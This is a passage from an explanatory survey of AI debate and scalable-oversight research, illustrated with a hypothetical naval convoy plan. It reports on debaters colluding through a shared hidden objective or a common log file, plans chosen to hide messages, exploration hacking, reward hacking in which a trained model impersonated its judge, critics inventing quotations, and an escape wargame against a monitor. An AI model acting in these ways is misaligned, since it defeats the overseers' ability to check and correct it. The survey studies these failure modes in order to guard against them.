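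Scoring a debate only as a win or loss can also encourage dishonesty. A Go player who is losing often starts a large fight, because a risky move offers some chance of winning and a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. Similarly, a planner that is losing the argument about the tanker might make a wild claim about enemy submarines. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge award a score between −1 and 1 instead. A reckless claim that usually fails would then lose points on average, but the judge would have to make finer judgements.

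*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how players learn in games this large when they repeat the game many times and try to keep their regret low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by making the best single move in every round. If both players keep their average regret low, their play, taken over all the rounds, approaches an equilibrium.

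The difficulty is the number of possible moves, N, which in a debate includes every sentence a planner could write. With statements of only 200 bits, N is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Earlier work had shown that, in general, a player needs more than the ability to compute the best reply to everything its opponent has done so far. Even with that ability, the regret of any efficient method can grow with the square root of N, which here is about 10³⁰.

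Adding random noise to the payoffs before choosing the best reply solves this problem. The noise keeps a player from reacting too predictably to its opponent's record, much as the coin toss did for the convoy. With the noise, regret over T rounds grows only with √(T × ln N). If each round is worth at most one point, about 14,000 debates would reduce the average regret to a tenth of a point, ignoring constant factors.

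The result is encouraging, but it treats finding the best reply as a single step. In a debate about a war plan, that step may mean finding the flaw, which is the hard part. The guarantee also covers the average of all the rounds, so it doesn't ensure that the last version of a planner is honest.

### Right on average

Suppose training works and reaches the equilibrium that the 2025 theorem describes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that A then answers correctly with probability greater than

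1 − 5ε

for a question drawn at random from the same distribution as the training questions. The number ε measures how far the real situation falls short of the ideal. Two of the five parts allow for questions on which A may lack a stable argument that it can defend. One allows for errors in B's probabilities, and the last two allow for training that stops slightly short of the equilibrium.

If ε is 1%, A is right more than 95% of the time, but the conditions are strict. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of splitting, honesty earns A only 1/256 of a point. Training must come within 1/25,600 of a point of the equilibrium, even though the last question alone can be worth a full point. At most one question in 25,600 can lack a stable argument, and at most one in 25,600 can have sub-claims that A can't answer. The proof's upper limit on the size of B contains a factor of about 655 million, though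 a trained B might be much smaller.

Trainers could at least check for success by measuring A's average payoff. If it falls below a known threshold, something has gone wrong. A high payoff is good evidence of honesty only if B is playing close to its best reply, because a weak or unwilling B would let a dishonest A score just as high.

The larger problem for a commander is that the guarantee covers only average accuracy. Suppose the planners train on 10,000 questions, and 20 of them concern convoys under threat of attack. If A gets all 20 wrong and everything else right, it is right 99.8% of the time, well within the guarantee. More training questions would not help if the proportion stayed the same. Trainers could include a larger share of convoy questions, but a real war may raise a question unlike any in training, and the theorem doesn't cover questions from outside the training distribution.

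Averages make sense for a system that answers thousands of small questions, where people can correct the occasional mistake. The island convoy involves a single decision, with 300 sailors aboard the ships, so its commander needs to know whether A is right about this plan.

### A guarantee for one plan

The 2026 protocol was designed to meet that need. Li and colleagues prove that if A's answer to a particular question is wrong, repeated debates on that question will expose the error with high probability, whatever strategy A uses, however unusual the question is, and however well A did in training.

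This protects the commander only if the headquarters holds the debates. Irving and colleagues originally expected trained agents to give answers without debating them. An undebated answer from A would have no such protection, because the 2026 theorem shows only that B can catch a lie, not that A will have stopped lying. In the earlier example with a ρ of 4, it took 191 runs to have a 95% chance of catching A.

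The guarantee also keeps most of the assumptions that were problems in earlier sections. People must answer the last question correctly, and the rule for combining sub-claims must be sound. An honest A must be able to answer every sub-claim it might have to defend, which is a strong demand in a war unlike any it has seen. If A can't, a good plan may lose. With the worst-case guarantee, the commander no longer depends on the training questions, but still depends on the staff's knowledge and on plans with slack.

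Planner B must also follow the rules. This is its best strategy if its goal is to win, but a trained planner may have a different goal.

### When both planners want the same thing

The points in a debate are zero-sum, but if both planners picked up the same hidden objective in training, they may care more about that objective. Suppose both prefer plans that put AI systems in control of the escort ships. A's southern plan does this, and B notices that the tanker won't be ready. If B values the plan's adoption three times as much as winning the debate, it does better to say nothing and lose.

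The two planners could cooperate in this way without exchanging messages. Copies of one network tend to reason alike, so each may be able to predict what the other will deliberately overlook. Two different models from one supplier could also share an objective if the supplier trained them with the same data and rewards, or if someone tampered with both.

Irving and colleagues consider the possibility that a capable agent breaks into the debate software and changes the scoring so that both sides win forever. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but would have no reason to do so if the two agents shared an objective. Irving and colleagues also reject rewarding both agents when both seem honest. Nobody has an independent definition of honesty, so the agents could earn the reward by agreeing on consistent lies.

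One argument is that agents that remember past debates have no reason to play differently from agents that don't, because the game is still zero-sum. This argument fails if the planners share an objective. Planner B could let planner A's plan pass today and expect the same favour when it proposes its own.

Cooperation would be easier still if the planners could exchange messages. If the headquarters runs A and B as separate copies but both can write to the same log file, they could use it to agree on which flaws B will leave out. The staff would have to check that the copies are isolated, even if their operators meant them to be.

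Shared blind spots can have the same effect without any hidden objective, and the commander can't tell whether B missed a flaw or chose to ignore it. Suppose one plan in ten contains a serious flaw that A has missed. If B catches nine out of ten of these flaws, one plan in a hundred gets through with a flaw, but if B misses exactly what A misses, one in ten does. The staff could test B by planting flaws in old plans, but they can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. B might catch all of these and still share A's blind spots.

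Buying the two planners from different suppliers would make a shared objective less likely and might reduce shared flaws. But the planners would probably differ in ability, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid by using the same network for both sides.

The 2026 protocol offers another solution, because B only calculates weights from the structure of the argument and makes a random choice. For a dozen sub-claims, the staff could probably write an ordinary program to do this, which would have no objective to share with A. But the program couldn't use knowledge about the world. A capable and honest B that knew about the tanker's contract would go straight to the tanker, while the program might need many runs to reach it.

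### Questioning a single planner

Replacing B with a program nearly removes the need for a second planner. *How to Avoid Debate*, a paper by Chen and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, removes it entirely. A single AI system, the prover, must convince a weaker verifier. The prover may tell any lie, and the verifier's checks have to catch it.

The main method applies to robust computations, whose results stay correct even if a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong. A wrong result therefore requires many wrong answers, so the verifier can find one by checking answers at random. If ε is 5%, for example, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer.

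The verifier must also check the questions, because A might have answered the wrong ones. Suppose the staff would ask about a second tanker only if the first is unavailable. A could falsely record the first tanker as available and base every later question on that error. A could also replace a hard question with an easy one. Chen and colleagues therefore make A prove that each question it is asked to reveal follows from the plan and the earlier answers. In one version, A first sends checksums, which are short summaries of its records that make it hard to change the records later to suit the verifier's checks.

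In a second case, the source of answers has a strict mathematical form called a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs to ask the source only one question. Any database can be converted into this form, so the method could in principle apply to port records or crate lists, but nobody knows how to write a commander's judgement as a polynomial.

Spot checks are equally likely to test any answer, which is a disadvantage for plans with one essential part. In the earlier example, the convoy could sail if the tanker and at least two of four escorts were ready. A single wrong answer about the tanker would change the result, but checking one of the five ships at random would find that error only 20% of the time. Li and colleagues' method gives the tanker more weight and would find the error 43% of the time. They describe the robustness condition as a special case of their own condition in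 which all weights are equal, although the two methods don't cover the same problems. The single-prover method needs the whole computation written out before it starts, while a debater can develop its argument during the debate.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes checking a single prover much more efficient. Because the prover is a computer program, the verifier can save a snapshot of it, ask one question, restore the snapshot and ask another. The prover answers each question with no record of the others, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. This resembles the cross-examination of separate copies, but it checks one planner and needs no honest opponent.

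In the protocol, an honest prover always succeeds, and a cheating one succeeds at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Five independent repetitions would reduce that limit to less than half a percent. The number of questions people must answer depends on ε, not on the size of the computation. The protocol uses no cryptography, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that certain codes are hard to break.

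Guan and colleagues also built a working version and tested it with a program that recognises handwritten digits in place of the human judge. The largest computation contained about 67 million questions to this program, and the verifier typically asked about 76. The protocol allowed less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of error. By the simple formula for random checks, 76 questions are enough for this only if about 30% of the answers must be wrong before the result is wrong, and few military plans could tolerate that many wrong answers.

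The verifier reduced computing time by less than it reduced the number of questions. After a one-time preparation step, it was faster than a direct calculation only at about seven million questions or more, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. But if a staff officer had to answer each question, the number of questions would matter far more than computing time.

Rewinding fails if A can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. A headquarters could prevent this by running the planner on its own isolated machines, but if it rented the planner over a network, it would have to trust the supplier to prevent it. The staff would also still have to turn its approval procedure into a fixed, robust computation. The method removes the need for an honest rival and the danger that two planners will collude, but it verifies only the result of that procedure.

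### Several good plans and a hidden objective

An honest verdict that a plan will succeed does not show why A chose that plan. Suppose 64 sailing schedules pass every test on the staff's list and differ only in details such as the hour of departure and the order in which the ships leave port. A proposes one of them, and an honest B agrees that it will work. The verdict is correct, but A could have chosen any of the 64.

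A could use this freedom to send a message, because a choice among 64 options carries six bits of information. If A were helping the enemy, one bit could reveal whether the ships were going north or south, and the other five could indicate the day of the refuelling. An enemy agent watching the harbour could read the message from the order of departure. A could also pursue an objective directly, for example by choosing only schedules that keep human crews away from the escorts' controls.

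Researchers call this the exploitable search problem. It arises when a task has many correct answers and a system can choose among them to serve its own objective without losing any reward. Rewarding plans more accurately doesn't help if the plans are equally good by the staff's standards. The staff could add a test for each harm it can think of, but A would still be free to serve its own objective in any respect the tests don't cover.

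One remedy is for the staff to choose at random among the acceptable plans. If three of 12 acceptable plans serve A's hidden objective, a random draw picks one of those three 25% of the time, whereas A would pick one every time. But the staff has to draw from a list that A didn't control, since A could write a list of 12 acceptable plans that all serve its objective.

Another proposal turns the choice into a second game between A and B:

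1. B secretly chooses a test that marks some plans as suspicious.
2. A proposes a plan without seeing the test.
3. If the test doesn't mark the plan, A wins.
4. If it does, B wins only if it can produce a plan that is about as good and that the test doesn't mark.

A doesn't know which test to expect, so B can exploit any habit in A's choices. With unlimited computing power and a simple pass-or-fail standard, A's best strategy is to choose at random among all the plans that pass. If each harmful plan has a harmless counterpart that is about as good, at least half of A's choices will be harmless. The theory doesn't yet show what happens with realistic computing power.

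Critics object that B could also choose tests that mark harmless plans, and so push a well-behaved A to choose harmful ones half the time. Supporters reply that B would favour narrow tests, and that tests for harm differ from their opposites because a plan can't easily fail many of them without looking bad. The critics would rather penalise a system for departing from what a person would have done. That may suit a headquarters well, because staff officers already write such plans and could supply examples. It would be less useful once the planner's best ideas were ones no officer would have had.

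Randomness also works better as a defence for many small decisions than for one large one. It stops A from building up a pattern of harmful choices across a thousand routine supply runs, but an even chance that the plan chosen for a single convoy serves a hidden objective would be alarming. If A and B share that hidden objective, B has no reason to look for the harmless alternative.

### What a safety case would require

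A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sketches one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument rests on four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest while in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

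The last claim excludes most uses in war. A research company can repeat an experiment if one result is false, and can keep training the system as it finds errors. The convoy's commander can't repeat the voyage, and may not learn for weeks whether A was wrong. A "mostly honest" planner could be acceptable for drafting the garrison's weekly supply requests, where a clerk can correct a mistake the next day. A commander deciding whether to sail would need the much stronger claim that this particular plan contains no serious deception.

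The first claim depends on the system making a real effort in training. Training can strengthen only behaviour that the system tries at least occasionally, so a system could deliberately avoid some behaviour to keep training from changing it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Suppose B never points out flaws in plans that give AI systems control of the escorts. Training would never reward B for doing so, B wouldn't learn to do it, and A's high payoff would look like a sign of honesty. The sketch therefore requires guarantees that the system explores enough of its options, which the theorems about equilibrium don't provide.

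The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the wider approach, arguing that safety cases for AI alignment mostly try to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. By that standard, a headquarters would have to start the safety case before it bought the planners. The case would also have to cover what happens if both planners are wrong, including who can turn the convoy back once it has sailed.

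## What have experiments shown about debate?

Researchers have tested whether people choose the right side after a debate and whether training on debates makes AI systems more accurate, neither of which theorems can establish. The tests have mostly used reading passages, mathematics, programming and factual claims. How far their results apply to the convoy depends on whether each task had a known right answer, whether the judge could check the evidence, and whether anything reacted to the decision.

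### Debates about a hidden text

In several early experiments, debaters could read and quote from a long passage that the judge couldn't see. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate could help such judges more than consultancy, the usual comparison, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), who review this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage weakened when the judge could also see the passage. The gain therefore probably came more from debaters finding the right quotation than from their exposing bad reasoning. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

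Debate could still help a headquarters when the planners have read material that the commander hasn't. If they have read 10,000 pages of port records, for example, a debate may lead one of them to quote the line that shows a tanker is in dock. But neither planner can quote the enemy's orders, because they don't have a copy.

### Human judges without a hidden text

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 human judges on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read either an exchange between AI systems or an exchange with one, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended assigned sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The experimenters balanced the groups so that about half the judges started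 with a false general belief about the topic.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group started ten points lower, so debate looks better when comparing changes in accuracy than when comparing final scores. The final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily arise by chance with about 100 judges per condition. After debate, judges were still wrong 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

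The judges' confidence was a useful but limited guide to their accuracy. Just over a quarter of the judges who had read a debate on the statement rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and they were right 75% of the time. If commanders judged debates equally well, those who felt this confident would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

Carro and colleagues found that combining verdicts worked better than relying on one judge. Groups of judges whose votes were weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before judges talked the debate over and 62.2% after. A headquarters might therefore benefit from collecting its officers' verdicts before they discuss the plan.

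*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19, on which many of the human judges already had firm views. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. This is encouraging for a staff that already favours one route, although the study used claims that could each be scored as true or false.

### Tricks that sway a judge

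A debater can also win through presentation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The judges hadn't read the story and relied on the debaters for the facts. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: arguing at greater length, using jargon, relying on logical fallacies, or exploiting the judge's tendency to stick with what they heard first. The researchers gave the trick to the side accusing the real culprit in some debates and to the side accusing an innocent suspect in others.

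On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which tricks worked. Only 30% of the judges correctly identified the side using a trick. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

The study's design probably makes the tricks look stronger than they would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also reused the opponent's speeches from the version without the trick, so the opponent could never point it out. In a real debate, Planner B could tell the commander that A was hiding a weak claim in jargon, but the study doesn't show how much that would help.

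Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories kept the same speaking order throughout, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap.

Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. This doesn't prove that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, since better judges may do so anyway. For the convoy, the tanker's location is physical evidence, while the enemy's plan for its submarines is closer to a motive.

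### A very persuasive planner

AI systems can now out-argue people who are extremely good at arguing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June. In these experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy. Each person rated a policy position from 0 to 100, talked with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again.

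The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. The AI system that had beaten them still led by 4.1 points after they had studied and practised against it.

The AI systems' lead disappeared when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. Without limits, they sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters took about a minute and a half to send 54 words. The limits reduced the AI systems' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate ones.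 The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was nearly unrelated to whether listeners felt that the other party had lied.

A commander therefore shouldn't expect to notice when an AI planner is making things up. Knowing the subject may help only a little, because the AI systems led the human persuaders by 5.4 points among better-informed listeners and by 7.0 points among less-informed ones. Limiting message length would make a planner less persuasive, but the AI systems restricted in this way still did as well as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by almost ten points. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, so it wouldn't fade before the convoy sails on day 8.

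These experiments had no opponent, so they resemble a briefing by one AI planner more than a debate. The persuasive effects of two equally persuasive planners might cancel out, which is one of the better reasons to have a second planner. But if planner B keeps quiet because it shares planner A's hidden objective, the commander hears only one side, as Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners did. The experiments also used policy questions with no right answer, and the effect might be smaller for a claim that a staff officer can check by telephone.

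### AI judges

Some protocols need hundreds of debates to examine one plan, so a headquarters might want an AI system to judge most of them. Elasky and colleagues tested AI judging on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the problem and the answer, so it could check the critic's objections.

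Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. In three pairs, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. They treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. A headquarters could test its own models for both conditions before relying on their verdicts.

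The critic's opening objection provided nearly all the benefit, so further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Longer debates may still be useful for military plans. In this experiment, each answer was short enough for the judge to inspect as a whole, so the debaters didn't need to narrow a dispute step by step.

When Carro and colleagues used AI judges in place of people, the effect of debate varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The strongest models already answered most questions correctly without debate, which left little room for improvement.

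Panels of AI judges did better when their members differed. Discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven different judges, but didn't help in panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Copies also tended to follow the majority even when it was wrong, and in panels of three, a lone judge that was right switched to the other judges' answer more often than one that was wrong. A headquarters that used several AI judges would have reason to choose different models.

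*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check, on the grounds that adversarial debate demands too much of the judge. The telephone call about the tanker's contract is one such point. But cooperation would need another safeguard against planners that share a hidden objective.

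### Training on debates

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the comparison group, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded if the judge accepted it. In the debate group, the same model also played a critic, which received a larger reward when the judge favoured the solution less. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

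Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. A headquarters that trained planners on questions without known answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so it would need a training method that didn't reduce accuracy after that point.

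Kenton and colleagues also compared earlier and later versions of the players and saw no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. It could gain nothing by endorsing a correct solution, whereas planner B in the convoy debate can agree with A. By the end of training, it rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when instructed to, and it often quibbled over the problem's wording. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. A commander who limits the planners' messages to make them less persuasive faces the same trade-off.

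A weaker judge made the problem worse. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. When the solver could reply, its accuracy returned almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. In another test, they used the right answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but it improved only slowly. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge. This counts against the hope that the honest side will naturally have the easier job.

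They also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and in some runs told the critic to mislead the judge as well. The solver learned to ignore its instruction because correct answers were rewarded more. With the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a prompt is probably easier to override than an objective learned in training.

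Other training results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on an easier set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several arguments and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting better criticisms improved it little further.

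None of these experiments tested the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for flaws that neither side can find. Carro and colleagues' review of the field lists it among the theoretical work. The training results therefore support a simple exchange of solution and criticism, but they don't show that a network can learn to state the probabilities the protocol needs.

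### A debate and a wargame

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with three other games in which an overseer tries to keep a possibly stronger AI system in check. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven. They used the results of many matches to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher.

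| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. More usefully, on three of the four question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were little or no better at misleading them. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and current models are much stronger.

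The wargame was set at OpenMind, a fictional company close to building an AI system with general human-level ability, and did not involve a military plan. One model played that system and tried to win people's trust and escape. A second model played a monitor that tried to stop it. In each of five simulated months, each player sent five actions to a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated the game by deciding what happened and telling each player what it could see. After the fifth month, the narrator decided whether the system had escaped. Most pairs of models played 50 games.

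In these games, unlike in the debates, an opponent acted against the overseer and could change its plans from month to month. But nobody argued before a judge, and there were no independent facts against which to check the narrator's rulings. The success rate may also depend partly on the kinds of stories that Gemini tends to generate. In 12% of the games, for example, the scientist whom the AI system tried to manipulate was named Dr Anya Sharma. A staff that used a language model to umpire its convoy wargame would have the same problem.

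### What remains untested

No judge in these experiments had to decide a debate about a military or strategic plan. The table compares the experiments' tasks with the convoy decision.

| Test | Known right answer? | Could the judge check the evidence? | Did anything react to the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages (Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues) | Yes | Partly, from quotations | No |
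| Science and technology claims (Carro and colleagues) | Yes | No source text to check | No |
| Detective stories (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No, the judge hadn't read the story | No |
| Programming and puzzles (Elasky and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mathematics training (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, by redoing the mathematics | The debaters adapted to the judge, but the problems stayed the same |
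| Policy persuasion (Hackenburg and colleagues) | No | Individual claims only, and listeners judged them poorly | No |
| Escape wargame (Engels and colleagues) | No, the narrator decided | No independent record | Yes, every month |
| Convoy decision | Not before the ships sail | Port and fuel records, but not enemy orders | Yes, if the enemy learns the route |

Every debate the researchers scored was about a question that already had a right answer. Judges did not have to forecast events, and no enemy could make a correct verdict wrong by changing its plans afterwards. The tests therefore leave out two of the main difficulties of the convoy decision.

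The experiments also used much shorter material than real military plans. The human judges read short exchanges about one statement or one crime, and the AI judges assessed one solution at a time. No judge faced hundreds of pages in which a single false claim could overturn the conclusion, so the experiments don't show whether debaters can find such a claim in a long argument.

The judges were mostly online volunteers. They had no military training, faced no wartime deadline and were not responsible for anyone's life. Experienced officers might judge better because they know the subject, or worse because they are tired and already committed to a plan.

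A military exercise with a human opposing force would test debate better than past operations would. The outcomes of past operations are known, but language models have probably read how famous battles ended, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether a plan was good. In an exercise, the controllers would know where the submarines were, and the opposing commander could move them once the convoy had sailed.

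## Which claims about a plan could debate still support?

Before the convoy sails, nobody can check whether it will get through, but the commander can have the planners debate narrower claims, some of which the staff can settle by day 8. These claims provide less information about the real voyage, so the commander still has to decide how much they matter.

### Claims the staff can look up

Suppose planner A claims the southern plan is feasible. The commander could instead ask A to defend smaller claims: the cargo fits into the six ships, each ship has enough fuel for every leg with a tenth to spare, no task starts before the vessels and berths it needs are free, and the planned track stays outside neutral waters. If one of these claims is false, planner B can point to the line in the plan that shows it, and an officer can check that line against a fuel table, a port schedule or a chart.

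A computer program could check much of this without a debate. B is more useful when the plan's figures agree with one another but conflict with a record elsewhere. If an internally consistent timetable has the tanker refuelling the convoy on day 16, B has to find the dock schedule that keeps the tanker in port until day 20. Very small errors can matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas in laws and contracts that cost governments and companies millions of dollars. If one annex of a convoy order gave the meeting time in local time and another gave it in Greenwich time, the tanker and the convoy would arrive hours apart.

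The wording of a claim determines whether the staff can check it. On day 3, an officer can't verify the prediction that the second tanker will be free on day 12, but can look up whether the port's records show a contract for it after day 12. A claim about the records is weaker than the prediction, because another fleet could sign a contract on day 4. Similarly, a lawyer can check whether the rules of engagement permit every action the plan orders, but not whether every escort captain will obey them.

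### Claims about a model

A can also claim only that, given this model and these inputs, the plan succeeds in at least 70% of runs. B can't defeat this claim by arguing that the model is unrealistic, because A hasn't said it is realistic. The judge only has to rerun the model to check it. This fits the theorems, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle include the output of other software as well as human judgement.

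To make the claim exact, the staff can again fix 1,000 random seeds, and A can state which of those runs succeed. B can then name any run that A reported wrongly. The share of runs that succeed is still only an estimate of the plan's success rate across all possible runs of the model. A plan that succeeds in 70% of all possible runs would usually succeed in 67% to 73% of a sample of 1,000.

The staff should draw the seeds after A has committed to a plan. Otherwise, A could choose a sailing hour that happens to avoid the storms in those 1,000 runs. A could also test many schedules and report only the best result. Li and colleagues give a similar example, an AI researcher that calculates hundreds of statistics and then analyses only the most surprising one. If 200 schedules each had a true success rate of 68%, and A scored each on a separate set of 1,000 runs, the best would typically score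 about 72%, but it would average 68% on new seeds.

### Robust Decision Making

Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and a British task force set sail a few days later. At the RAND Corporation, sceptics of combat simulations challenged advocates to predict the fighting before the ships arrived. The advocates declined, saying their models provided insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics questioned the value of that insight.

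Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed, is a way to use models that can't predict. Analysts run a model many times under different assumptions to find out when a plan fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps, which would work as follows for the convoy:

1. The commander and staff agree on the goal, the choices open to them and the uncertainties that matter. The goal might be four ships unloaded by day 30, and the uncertainties might include the weather, the tanker's readiness and the submarines' positions.
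2. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and record whether it meets the goal.
3. They look for what the failures have in common. The southern plan might fail mainly when the tanker is late and the seas are also rough.
4. They compare the plans and weigh fewer failures against the extra cost. If no plan is good enough, they revise one and start again.

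Nobody has to agree on how likely each future is, which helps when the result depends on a decision that someone else hasn't made yet. In 2007, the US Congress debated whether to renew a law under which the government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The cost to taxpayers depended partly on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed it would pay them nothing, and estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts let the payment vary from nothing to full compensation, along with 16 other uncertain values. They found that the law would save taxpayers money over a wide range of assumptions. The convoy's staff could vary the submarines' positions in the same way, without first predicting where the submarines will go.

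*Multi-Objective Robust Decision-Making Approach to a Joint Problem Under Deep Uncertainty* (Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah, 2026) applies a version of RDM to a hypothetical case based on the Royal Australian Navy's plan to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones by the mid-2050s. The navy needs enough trained crew throughout the change but doesn't want to pay for people it can't use. A computer search based on best estimates produced 28 strategies for recruiting, promoting and rotating crews, each with a different balance between available submarines and staff costs.

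Turan and colleagues then tested every strategy in 20,000 scenarios that differed in how many people leave the navy and when the new submarines arrive. The simulation covered 2020 to 2062 in three-month steps. A strategy failed in a scenario if it kept fewer than five submarines operational on average. They also tried a method that tests for robustness during the search instead of afterwards. It found more robust strategies but needed about ten times as much computation.

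The study defines failure by the average number of working submarines, so it can miss long shortages. A fleet with two working submarines for ten years and six for the other 32 would average just over five and pass. The simulation also has no enemy trying to make the strategies fail.

A study closer to combat, *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016), tested mixes of air-launched weapons against many thousands of simulated 20-year series of military campaigns. The most robust strategy depended on the rules for restocking after each campaign as well as on the mix of weapons, so a debate that considered only the weapons would have missed part of the answer.

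### Debating a list of scenarios

Suppose the staff writes 1,000 scenarios for the convoy. Each one fixes the weather, the loading time, the date the tanker is ready, the range of the enemy's missiles and the movements of its submarines. A claims that the southern plan fails in fewer than 50 of them. One failure wouldn't refute this, so A must also say which scenarios the plan fails in, and it lists 30.

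B runs the model on the other 970 scenarios and finds that the plan also fails in scenario 412. In that scenario, the tanker is two days late and the seas are rough for ten days, so the ships arrive on day 31. B names the scenario and the staff reruns it. Under a strict rule, A loses if B is right, because A could have run the scenario itself. Under a more lenient rule, B would have to name 20 missing failures to bring the total to 50. If the planners disagree about what happens in scenario 412, the halving protocol can narrow their dispute to a single hour of the voyage.

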